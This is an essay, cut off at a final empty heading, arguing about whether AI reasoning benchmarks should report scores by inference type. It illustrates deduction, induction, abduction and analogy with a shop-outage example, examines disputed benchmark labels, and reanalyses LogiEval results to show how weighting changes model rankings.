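# Should AI evaluations be stratified by the type of inference a task demands?

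## Four kinds of inference and how AI systems are tested

An inference is a step from premises, the things a reasoner takes as given, to a conclusion. Philosophers usually sort inferences into deduction, induction and abduction, and researchers who study reasoning in AI often add analogy. A mathematician who proves a theorem uses deduction. A pollster who projects an election from a sample uses induction, and a doctor who works back from symptoms to a disease uses abduction. A judge who extends an old ruling about bottled drinks to a badly repaired lift argues by analogy.

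Developers and researchers usually grade an AI system's reasoning without separating these kinds of inference. They give the system a set of questions and publish the percentage it got right. Most of the systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text. A reasoning test for such a model may mix questions that call for a proof with questions that call for a diagnosis, and one percentage covers both. The alternative is to sort the questions by the kind of inference they demand and report a score for each kind.

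### One outage, four inferences

Suppose an online shop stops taking orders at 2:09 one morning. The engineer on call finds three facts in the logs. An automatic software update ran at 2:05. The order database stopped answering at 2:09. Since then, the checkout servers have been resending every failed request once a second. The engineer can reason from these facts in four ways, each of which adds something that isn't in the logs.

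Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if the premises are. Here the engineer adds a rule that the shop cannot complete an order unless the database answers. The database is not answering, so the shop cannot complete an order. A good deduction is valid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, this means that no argument of the same form could lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A valid argument can still have a false premise. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the AI literature, illustrates deduction with the premises that all apples are red and that this fruit is an apple. It follows that the fruit is red, even though the first premise is false because some apples are green. Logicians call a valid argument "sound" only if its premises are also true.

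Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to further cases. Suppose the engineer has a record of twelve earlier outages that began within minutes of an update, and reinstalling the previous version brought the shop back in eleven of them. The engineer concludes that it will probably work tonight too. The quality of an induction depends on its evidential strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) explains that the premises of a valid deduction support its conclusion totally, whereas those of a good induction support it to a degree, which some logicians measure on a numerical scale. Twelve past outages support the engineer's conclusion better than two would, but they support it less if the company has since replaced its database.

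Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The engineer asks why the database went silent four minutes after an update. Changing the setting that lets the database accept connections would explain the silence, so the engineer suspects that the update changed it. The logs do not mention such a change, so the engineer is proposing a cause that nobody has observed, whereas induction would extend a pattern in the records.

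The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction". Logicians before Peirce had mostly recognised only deduction and induction. Peirce arrived at a further kind by rearranging a single argument about balls in an urn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* reconstructs:

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the balls in this urn are red. These balls come from this urn. | These balls are red. |
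| Induction | These balls come from this urn. These balls are red. | All the balls in this urn are red. |
| Abduction | All the balls in this urn are red. These balls are red. | These balls come from this urn. |

Peirce later gave abduction its own schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out. Someone observes a surprising fact, C; if A were true, C would be "a matter of course"; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the premises, so the schema cannot describe how anyone comes to think of A.

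Gilbert Harman's "inference to the best explanation", from 1965, has stricter requirements and a stronger conclusion. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes passages in which a reasoner infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would, and must therefore be able to reject the rivals. Harman expected this judgement to depend on which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and on which explains more.

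By that standard, the engineer still has to compare the changed setting with other explanations. A full disk or a failed network switch would also stop a database from responding, but only the changed setting explains the timing, which would otherwise be a coincidence. Explanatory merit of this sort makes an abduction good, but it is much vaguer than validity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), philosophers do not understand virtues such as simplicity particularly well. The difference between Peirce and Harman persists in AI research. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, found that some researchers use "abduction" to mean producing an explanation and others use it to mean picking one from a list.

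Analogy applies a relation known in one case to another case with a matching structure. Last spring the shop's mail server broke down. The program that sends receipts kept resending messages to it, and the server could not catch up until the engineers stopped the resending. Tonight the checkout servers are doing the same to the database, so the engineer infers that pausing them will let the database recover. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the mail failure is the source and the database failure is the target. Because the two are alike in certain known respects, the target plausibly shares a further feature of the source or has one like it.

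Only some likenesses support an analogy. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people who draw an analogy carry over the relations between things and discard the attributes of the things themselves. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) compares a battery to a reservoir. The analogy is only that both store energy and release it to drive something else, so it doesn't matter whether both are cylindrical. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

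Gentner adds that people prefer relations that are connected to each other, especially by cause and effect, to isolated ones. So it matters much more that resending caused the overload in the spring than that both failures happened before dawn. A good analogy is therefore one whose relations match. Gentner's later encyclopedia article *Analogy* (2025) lists the checks: the correspondences must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what the reasoner already knows about the target, and the inference should bear on the goal if there is one.

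Depending on the conclusion, the engineer would post a notice to customers, reinstall the old version, open the settings file, or pause the checkout servers. If the real problem is overload, an hour spent in the settings file would be wasted.

### True premises, false conclusions

Only deduction protects a reasoner who starts from true premises. Induction, abduction and analogy can all go wrong although every premise is true.

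Most people who live in Chelsea are rich and John lives in Chelsea, but John may not be rich. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry have a row that ends their friendship, and someone later sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up, but they may be former business partners with money matters to settle. Abduction can also fail because, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the best explanation a reasoner has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot" that doesn't include the true one. In an argument by analogy from 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have inhabitants, but nobody has found any.

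Philosophers call such inferences ampliative because their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain. This makes them both useful and risky. The engineer cannot deduce why the database failed from the three facts in the logs.

New information also affects the kinds differently. Suppose the engineer learns that a second database, which received no update, also went silent at 2:09. Every earlier premise is still true, but the changed setting now looks like a poor explanation. The deduction that the shop cannot complete orders still holds. The premises of a deductive question settle its answer, but the best answer to the other kinds of question can change with what else the solver knows, so the author of such a question has to decide how much outside knowledge to allow.

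Philosophers disagree about several of the boundaries between these kinds of inference. Harman treated good inductions as a special case of inference to the best explanation, and Peirce wavered over whether analogies were inductions or abductions.

### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Each task, called an item, consists of a question and either a correct answer or a rule for marking. Liu and colleagues reprint two items from benchmarks of logical reasoning. One comes from ConTRoL, a set of 8,325 questions taken from recruitment exams for jobs such as banking and policing. In this item, ten new television shows began in September: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news magazines. Seven were still running in January, and five of those were sitcoms. The task is to decide whether at least one of the cancelled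 shows must have been a drama. The answer is yes, by deduction, because three shows were cancelled, none of them was a sitcom, and there were only two news magazines.

The other item comes from LogiQA, which draws on the Chinese civil service exam. In it, investigators for a programme on astrology recruited twenty volunteers born under Gemini, found all of them more sociable than average and concluded that birth signs influence personality. The solver must choose the method's worst flaw from four options. The correct answer is that unsociable people rarely volunteer for such things. To see this, the solver must judge the strength of an induction. Both items fall under "logical reasoning", and both are marked only as right or wrong.

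Aggregate accuracy, the usual headline figure, is the share of all items that a system answers correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, consists of about 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, computer science and the humanities. The leading model had about 38% of them right when Leelawat and Griffin (2026) reviewed the field in *Watson & Holmes*. That figure does not show whether the questions the model missed called mainly for proofs, generalisations or explanations.

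Leelawat and Griffin also distinguish completion models from reasoning models. A completion model continues the text it receives, though a user can ask it to think step by step. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model with rewards for both correct final answers and readable traces. A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a trace that reads like a deduction is weak evidence that the model used deduction.

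Leelawat and Griffin's benchmark mixes several kinds of inference in a single test. They adapted a detective board game in which players use deduction, induction and abduction to solve a mystery. The models received the evidence in instalments and answered open-ended questions, which were scored by an automated grader that the researchers had checked against human markers. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to roughly the top 5%. About half of the gain came from steady improvement between releases, and the rest came from a jump when reasoning models arrived. Those models also had an advantage at inductive reasoning early in a case, when there was little evidence. This is weak evidence, from one game, that progress may differ between kinds of inference, and the overall ranking does not show that difference.

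### Scores for separate groups

Stratified evaluation means sorting test items into groups, or strata, and reporting results for each group. Medical researchers do the same with patients. Suppose 800 people take a new painkiller in a trial, 600 of them under 65 and 200 older. It works for 360 of the younger patients (60%) and 40 of the older ones (20%), which is 50% of patients overall. A doctor who relied on the overall figure would greatly overestimate the drug's chance of helping an 80-year-old.

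With AI systems, the strata would be the inference types, and a system's profile would be its scores across them. The parallel with medicine is imperfect because an exam question's inference type is harder to identify than a patient's age, which a trial nurse can read off a form. A model may also reach the answer by a route the question's author didn't anticipate.

Dissatisfaction with plain accuracy does not by itself favour this remedy. Liu and colleagues call accuracy insufficient for judging logical reasoning, but the additional measures they describe are different ones, such as whether a model gives the same answer to logically equivalent questions. The case for labelling items by inference type and scoring each type separately needs an argument of its own. It has five premises, and anyone who rejects one of them can resist the conclusion:

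1. Evaluators can sort tasks by inference type, well enough that competent people mostly agree on the labels.
2. Models' profiles differ across the types. A model that is good at one kind of inference may be noticeably worse at another, for reasons other than the difficulty or wording of the items.
3. A pooled score hides this difference.
4. The difference matters for decisions: someone who chooses, deploys or supervises a model would act otherwise on learning of it.
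5. Separate scores are worth their cost, which includes labelling the items and writing enough of each type to give a reliable figure.

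## When a task can be said to demand one kind of inference

To score each inference type separately, evaluators must first classify each question. A label such as "deductive" can describe the question itself, the usual way of solving it, or what a particular model did, and people who mean different things by it will disagree about which questions it fits.

Finding the sum of the first hundred odd numbers looks like a deductive task, because the answer, 10,000, follows from the rules of arithmetic. But many pupils would add up the first few odd numbers, notice that the totals run 1, 4, 9, 16, and guess that the first hundred add up to 100 squared, which is induction. A language model may do neither and simply repeat the answer, because the sum appears in many textbooks.

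Here, "support" means the logical relation between a task's premises and its correct answer, "method" means what a typical solver would do to find that answer, and "process" means what a given model actually does.

In *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) define types of inference by how the premises support the conclusion. They class a non-deductive argument as inductive if its conclusion generalises beyond the premises, and as abductive if its conclusion adds something more specific, usually an explanation. They note that these two types can overlap.

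Of the three, a test author can determine only support from the question and its answer key. The usual method depends on who is solving, since a mathematician would prove what the pupils guess. Nobody can tell the process from the question, though researchers try to get closer to it by labeling the individual steps of a reasoning trace. So the labels in a stratified evaluation have to describe support. The resulting profile shows which kinds of question a model answers correctly, and a high score on the inductive questions is only indirect evidence that the model reasons inductively.

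### Two swapped labels

Some disagreements about which kind of inference a task demands can be resolved by checking how well the premises support the answer. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced twenty simple question-answering tasks known as bAbI. In one example from task 15, sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, and the solver has to say what Gertrude is afraid of. In one from task 16, Lily is a swan and is white, Greg is a swan, and the solver has to give Greg's colour, which is white according to the answer key.

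*A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) swaps the labels of these two examples, listing task 15 as a benchmark for induction and task 16 as a benchmark for deduction. Weston and colleagues called task 15 "Basic Deduction" and task 16 "Basic Induction", and the survey's own definitions support those labels. If the premises are true, Gertrude must be afraid of wolves, but Greg could be a black swan. *Selection-Inference* (2022) keeps the original labels, and so does *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023), whose results the survey discusses on the same page. The swap looks like a slip that a second reader would probably have caught. Anyone who built a profile from the survey's list would report a model's deduction score as its induction score.

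Another label in the survey is harder to attribute to carelessness. EntailmentBank is a dataset in which a system builds a tree of steps from known facts to an answer. Peng and colleagues call it inductive, as do Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *LogiDynamics*. Yang and colleagues list it as deductive, and so does *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* In logic, the premises of a valid deduction entail its conclusion, so the deductive label is better if every step in the tree really is an entailment.

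Even task 16 is less clearly inductive than its name suggests. Inferring one swan's colour from another's looks like an analogy, although a weak one by Gentner's standard because the swans share a kind and not a structure. Weston and colleagues also supply training examples, which should contain whatever background knowledge the test questions require. If a system has learned from many such stories that animals of one species share a colour, it can deduce Greg's colour from that rule. Whether the task then demands induction or deduction depends on whether the rule counts as a premise. Weston and colleagues left a full analysis of both kinds of inference to later work.

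### What counts as a premise

The same question explains a longer-running disagreement about CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories about invented families. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother, Boyd. Boyd later takes his son, Jim, to a baseball game. The solver has to work out that Brett is Jim's grandfather.

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) presents inferring family relations from text as a test of inductive reasoning, and *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023) and *PBEBench* (2025) list it as one. But the paper on the prototype, *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (2018), described the task as "deducing family relations from text", and Yang and colleagues also say that it requires deduction. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026)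 uses it to test a method for abductive problems.

These labels are all reasonable, because they rest on different assumptions about what the solver starts with. Sinha and colleagues wrote a set of kinship rules and generated families that obey them. They chose a relation to ask about and worked backwards to facts that, together with the rules, imply it. The puzzle is therefore deductive for a solver who has the rules.

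The systems tested in 2019 did not have the kinship rules. They trained on stories with answers and had to learn from them that, for example, a father's father is a grandfather, which is induction. They then had to apply these rules to new families and in new combinations.

A current language model usually sees one story with no training on the others, and it has already learned what a grandfather is. It therefore has nothing left to induce, but it must supply rules that the story leaves out. Cotnareanu and colleagues call a problem deductive if the premises imply either the statement in question or its negation, and abductive if they imply neither, so that the solver has to add some common knowledge.

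Their example of abductive inference comes from a children's worksheet about the arctic fox, whose coat turns white in winter. The question is whether it does so because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A logic program given only the text cannot answer this, but a child who knows that white reflects light can. This is a broad use of "abductive", since the child fills a gap in an argument rather than explaining a surprising observation. Many logicians would call the inference a deduction with an unstated premise.

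Some unstated premises are easy to miss. If Frank and Boyd have the same mother but different fathers, Brett is not Jim's grandfather. The expected answer depends on a simplification of kinship that Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

The right label therefore depends on both the question and the set-up. "Inductive" was a fair description of CLUTRR when researchers trained systems on its stories, but it does not describe the task for a model that gets the same stories without having been trained on them. An evaluator who copies the label from the 2019 paper will put that model's score in the wrong stratum.

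### Puzzles with more than one step

Other questions combine several inferences. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1938, shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing. Suppose the squares in each row shrink from left to right, and each row has one white, one grey and one black square. The last row begins with a large black square and a medium white one, so the missing square is small and grey. The solver has to find the rules in the complete rows, then apply them to the last one.

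Researchers have classified puzzles like this under several types of inference. Salimi and colleagues classify Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, as abduction because the solver infers a hidden rule that explains the examples. Zheng and colleagues treat Raven's matrices as analogies between rows. By the definitions of Yang and colleagues, finding the rule is induction and applying it is deduction. The puzzle as a whole is not deductive, because a strange rule could fit the first two rows and produce a different last square.

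One way to deal with such a puzzle is to split it. Zheng and colleagues tested finding a rule and applying it separately, using puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. Three models wrote a correct rule for 39% of the puzzles on average. When the researchers supplied the correct rule, the models applied it correctly 90% of the time. A wrong answer to the whole puzzle would therefore usually come from failing to find the rule.

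A right answer also doesn't show that a model found the right rule. When the same three models had to write a rule and then use it, they solved 41% of the puzzles, slightly more than the share for which they wrote a correct rule. A wrong rule sometimes gives the right output for one list. The models could also see the examples again in the second step, so they may have ignored their own rule.

Some multiple-choice mysteries, which Salimi and colleagues count as abduction, can be solved by elimination alone. Suppose a necklace disappears and the question names four suspects, one of whom must be the thief. The cook was in hospital that night, the gardener was abroad and the nephew was in a police cell. It follows that the lodger took the necklace, and the solver needs no theory of why. The philosopher Alexander Bird calls this kind of elimination "Holmesian inference". But if the nephew's alibi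 is only a friend's word, the solver has to use abduction, judging whether the lodger's guilt explains the evidence better than a lie by the friend.

So the right label can depend on the wording of one alibi, and a single label for a whole collection of mysteries will be wrong for some of them. The list of suspects also matters, because it supplies the premise that the thief is one of four people and means the solver does not have to think of suspects.

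A solver can sometimes find the answer by elimination even when the support for it is abductive. In an example that Peng and colleagues reprint, someone walks into a maths class and ends up failing. The solver must choose whether the better explanation is that the person saw a string by the door or that they hadn't studied for the test. Not studying is the better explanation, but a solver can pick it just by noticing that string has nothing to do with failing.

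### Disputes about the types themselves

The difficulty so far has been classifying questions under fixed definitions. Philosophers also disagree about whether the types of inference are distinct.

Harman argued that good inductions should be treated as inferences to the best explanation. Someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white must assume that the sample is not misleading, as it would be if a collector had kept only the white ones. On Harman's view, they are judging that the generalisation explains the observations better than a selective collector would. One objection is that a generalisation does not explain its instances, since each swan is white because of its genes, not because other swans are white. A defender of Harman can reply that the generalisation instead explains why an observer has met only white swans.

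The philosopher Richard Fumerton argued in 1980 for the opposite reduction. Someone who sees footprints on a beach infers that a person has walked there. For Fumerton, this is reasonable only because people have found in the past that footprints appear where someone has walked. Once the reasoner states that premise, the argument is an ordinary induction. Fumerton's account works less well for atoms than for footprints, because the scientists who first inferred that atoms exist had no record of anyone having observed them.

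The dispute affects labelling because induction and abduction are hard to tell apart by how the premises support the conclusion alone. Salimi and colleagues compare deduction, induction and abduction on three logical properties, including whether a conclusion goes beyond its premises and whether new information can overturn it. Induction and abduction match on all three. An annotator therefore has to check whether the conclusion is about more cases of a pattern or about a cause that would account for the facts.

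Analogy may not be a basic type of inference. Aristotle analysed argument from example as a generalisation followed by a deduction. In his example, Thebes fought its neighbour Phocis and the war was an evil, so wars against neighbours are evils; Thebes is a neighbour of Athens, so Athens should not fight it. But people often draw an analogy without being able to state the rule behind it. A judge may extend a ruling on bottled drinks to a badly repaired lift without having decided whether it also covers ladders. In Gentner's theory, too, the reasoner carries relations directly from one case to the other. To label a task as analogical, it is probably enough that the solver is given a source case and no rule.

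John Norton, a philosopher of science, raised a more general doubt in 2003 when he argued that local facts license inductions and that no universal form does. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all samples of bismuth do. But if some samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't infer that all samples of wax do, even though the inference has the same form. Samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. Critics ask how anyone could know such a fact without another induction, which would need a licensing fact of its own. Norton replies that facts in different parts of science support one another, so no fact has to come first.

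Evaluators can still sort questions despite these arguments, since a sorting rule can be useful without matching a deep division in logic. Norton's argument does make the scores harder to interpret. If background facts make an induction good, a model's induction score partly measures its knowledge of the subjects the questions cover. A score on inductive questions that were all about chemistry would be weak evidence of how well the model handles induction in other subjects. None of these disputes undermines the distinction between deduction and other kinds of inference, which is the one evaluators can draw with most confidence.

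### The same analogies by three routes

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that a question's label only loosely constrains how a model answers it. They collected 3,854 analogies from existing datasets, consisting of word pairs, picture pairs, and Raven's matrices written out as symbols. They gave these to ten language models, some text-only and some able to handle pictures, and had the models answer by three routes. In the direct route, which the researchers call induction, the model gave only its answer. In the two-step route, which they call abduction followed by deduction, the model first wrote down the pattern and then, in response to a second prompt, used it to answer. In the free route, the model reasoned in writing however it liked.

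The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. Zheng and colleagues used the pictures only in multiple-choice form.

| Questions | Direct | Free | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, multiple choice | 55.7 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Pictures, multiple choice | 38.9 | 51.5 | 53.9 |
| Symbols, multiple choice | 28.6 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| Words, written answer | 23.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Symbols, written answer | 19.2 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

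The two-step route did best on multiple-choice questions, by a small margin for words and a large one for pictures. Its lead over direct answers was 8 points on easy questions and 12 on hard ones. Direct answers did best when the models had to write out the missing symbols themselves. The same reversal occurred with the number-list puzzles and a set of translations into an invented language.

Zheng and colleagues followed earlier work in counting a direct answer as induction and did not observe how the models arrived at it, so the table is not a reliable comparison of induction and abduction. A model that answers at once may be recalling something or applying a rule that it does not write down. The routes also differ in how much the model writes. The free route prescribes no type of inference, yet for pictures it gained almost 13 points over direct answers, compared with 15 for the two-step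 route. Most of the two-step route's gain may therefore come from writing things out.

The length of the text before the answer may also explain part of the reversal. Zheng and colleagues inserted 400 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless filler before the answers to the number-list puzzles. A small model's score on direct answers fell from 25.6% to 9.2%, and a larger model's fell from 47.6% to 40.4%. The filler contains no inference, so a long text before the answer can lower scores by itself. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that precise rules are difficult to write, which the 39% figure supports.

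The author of a question can determine what supports its answer but has little control over how a model reaches it. On the number lists, DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, repeatedly proposed a rule and checked it, averaging 3.9 rounds for easy puzzles and 6.5 for hard ones. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would score higher, but that does not affect the lesson for labelling.

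### What makes a label defensible

Evaluators can meet most of these difficulties with a written rule that annotators apply to one question at a time. The cases above suggest a rule along these lines:

1. List everything the solver has to work with, including any training examples and the background knowledge that the author takes for granted.
2. If the answer could not be false when all of that is true, label the question deductive.
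3. Otherwise, look at the answer. A general rule or a further case of a pattern makes the question inductive, and a proposed cause makes it abductive. If the solver has to carry a relation over from a source case, label it analogical.
4. If the solver needs steps of different types, label the question mixed and record the steps.

Under this rule, the question about Gertrude is deductive and the question about Greg is inductive. CLUTRR's label depends on the set-up, and the Raven grid belongs in the mixed group. Evaluators could also defend other rules, as long as they publish the one they use.

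At least two people should then label the questions independently and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose that two annotators label 200 questions and agree on 160, or 80%. If each calls 70% of the questions deductive and 10% each of the other three types, they would agree on 52% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

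Here κ is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale from 1977. Evaluators should also report which types the annotators confuse. If they nearly always agree about deduction but often disagree about induction and abduction, a combined score for those two would be less misleading than separate ones.

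The mixed label has a precedent in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025), which sorts its datasets into deductive, inductive, abductive and "Mixed-Form", a category that covers both hybrid and ambiguous reasoning. It would be better to label these separately. A grid puzzle is hybrid because it takes two steps, which everyone can identify. A question is ambiguous if annotators cannot agree on a label, which may mean that its author left out a premise. The author can repair or drop an ambiguous question, but a hybrid one may be what the evaluator wants to test.

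A mixed group also tempts evaluators to put every hard-to-classify question there, so they need to report its size. If half the questions end up in it, the scores for the four types describe only the other half of the test.

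## What an overall accuracy score hides

A system's aggregate accuracy depends on how well it answers each type of question and on how many questions of each type the test contains. Let w(t) be the share of items that belong to type t, and a(t) the system's accuracy on those items. Its aggregate accuracy, A, is then

A = Σ w(t) × a(t)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the types. The shares add up to 1, so A is a weighted mean and always lies between the system's lowest type score and its highest. Anyone who publishes a plain percentage has therefore chosen a set of weights, often just the proportions in which they happened to collect questions. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, complain that researchers seldom think about this choice. Their example is BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, whose overall score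 gives a task about sports as much weight as one about causal reasoning.

Suppose a test has 50 deductive questions and 50 abductive ones. An imaginary model called Alder gets 45 of the deductive questions right and 30 of the abductive ones. Another, Birch, gets 30 of the deductive questions right and 45 of the abductive ones. Both score 75%, although Alder is much better at deduction and Birch at abduction. If the test's author replaces 20 of the abductive questions with deductive ones as difficult as those already on the test, Alder's expected score rises to 81% and Birch's falls to 69%, even though neither model has changed.

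A small group's poor results can disappear in an overall accuracy score, as with the older patients in the painkiller trial. Burnell and colleagues describe a program that sorted photographs of faces into male and female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes the extreme case of a system that has respectable overall accuracy but is wrong about every member of one group.

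### When two models take different tests

One model can also beat another on every type of inference and still have lower overall accuracy, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with early Covid-19 figures. The share of patients who died was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China. Italy's overall share was higher because more of its patients were old.

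This can't happen if both models answer the same questions. The weights are then identical, so the gap between Alder and Birch is

A(Alder) − A(Birch) = Σ w(t) × [a(t) for Alder − a(t) for Birch]

If Alder is more accurate than Birch on every type of inference, it will also score higher overall when both models are tested on the same mix of questions. The overall ranking can reverse only if the mixes differ. Suppose Alder scores 70% on deductive questions and 90% on analogical ones, while Birch scores 65% and 85%. If Alder's test is four-fifths deductive and Birch's is only one-fifth deductive, with the rest analogical, Alder gets 74% overall and Birch gets 81%, so Birch looks like the better model.

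People compare scores from different mixes of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) classified the questions in several versions of MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark. More than half of the English questions were about the humanities and social sciences, whereas 76% of the questions in a Korean version were about science, technology, engineering or mathematics. So a model's Korean score may be lower than its English one because of the subjects rather than the language. Adaptive tests carry a similar risk, since each model's next question depends on its earlier answers.

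### LogiEval's scores by type

When models have all taken the same test, the problem is the milder one illustrated by Alder and Birch. LogiEval, a benchmark of logical reasoning, has enough published detail to show how much that problem matters. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which was assembled from practice material for human exams, including the Chinese civil service exam, the American law school admission test and Indian banking exams. It has 6,235 questions in English or Chinese: 3,681 deductive, 1,214 inductive, 961 abductive and 379 analogical.

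The researchers labeled each question as one of the four types, with no mixed category. A small language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed each label, using instructions that described each type in a few words, such as "Generalizes from examples" for induction. Three people then reviewed each label, and the majority decided.

Liu and colleagues report good agreement between the annotators, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 (Cohen's kappa extended to more than two people). But the instructions they reproduce told annotators to judge whether a conclusion was valid, invalid or uncertain, not to name the type of inference. The 0.72 may therefore not measure agreement on the type labels. If it does, it is probably too high, because the annotators were checking a model's suggestions and people tend to go along with suggestions.

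The researchers tested seven reasoning models. These are the percentages of correct answers, rounded to one decimal place:

| Model (developer) | Deductive | Inductive | Abductive | Analogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 77.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 77.6 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
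| Grok 3 (xAI) | 73.7 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 74.7 | 84.1 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 72.6 | 78.6 | 86.0 | 90.5 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 77.2 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 87.9 |

All seven models date from early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The results still show what an overall score hides, but they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

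A different model leads on each type of inference. DeepSeek-R1 is best at deduction, Grok 3 at induction, o4-mini at abduction and Qwen3-235B at analogy. The seven models average 87% on analogy, 84% on abduction, 82% on induction and 76% on deduction. However, Salimi and colleagues compared results from many datasets and found that models often do worse at abduction than at deduction.

### Three winners from one set of scores

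Liu and colleagues also publish a total for each model, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks first with 81.41%. The other two columns below show totals recalculated from the type scores. One weights each type by its number of questions, as the formula requires, and the other weights the four types equally.

| Model | Published total | Weighted by number of questions | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | **81.4** | 79.4 | 81.6 |
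| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.8 | **80.6** | 82.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.3 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| o4-mini | 79.8 | 79.2 | **83.2** |
| Grok 3 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.1 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.7 | 76.9 | 81.9 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranks first when the four inference types are weighted by their number of questions, although it leads on none of them. When the types are weighted equally, o4-mini ranks first and DeepSeek-R1 drops to sixth. Some of the margins, such as o4-mini's 0.2-point lead over Gemini with equal weights, are tiny and could be due to chance.

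Deductive questions make up 59% of LogiEval and analogical ones 6%, so a point gained on deduction adds almost ten times as much to the total as a point gained on analogy. A model that got every analogical question wrong and everything else right would score 94%. DeepSeek-R1 is the best model at deduction, but it does not rank first overall. It would overtake Gemini only if deductive questions made up about 88% of the test and the other three types kept their present proportions to one another.

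DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both have an overall accuracy of 79.4% when weighted by the number of questions, but DeepSeek-R1 leads by less than two points on each of three inference types, while QwQ-32B leads by more than five on abduction. Among the seven models, no model beats another on all four types. Weighting the types differently could reverse the order of any pair, though a few pairs would need extreme weights.

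The published totals also don't match the scores by question type. Each question has exactly one type, so a model's total should equal the average of its scores by type, weighted by the number of questions in each, apart from rounding. The published total is higher for every model, by 0.1 points for Gemini and 2.0 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers set aside about 65 questions as examples, but that is too few to explain a two-point gap.

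Liu and colleagues also break the results down by question format, and these results conflict with the breakdown by type. Averaging the format scores, weighted by number of questions, gives Qwen3-235B about 82.5%, the highest of the seven models, but averaging the type scores the same way gives it 76.9%, the lowest. The same set of answers cannot produce both averages, so at least one of the tables must contain errors or rest on a different set of answers.

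These figures show how far weights can move a ranking, but not which of the seven models was best. To find that out, a reader would need every model's result on every question. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish those results, and they cite a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard reporting form in which evaluators explain how overall and subgroup results are related and what weights they used. An evaluator who tried to fill in that part of the form for LogiEval would have noticed the mismatch.

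### What the paper makes of its own scores

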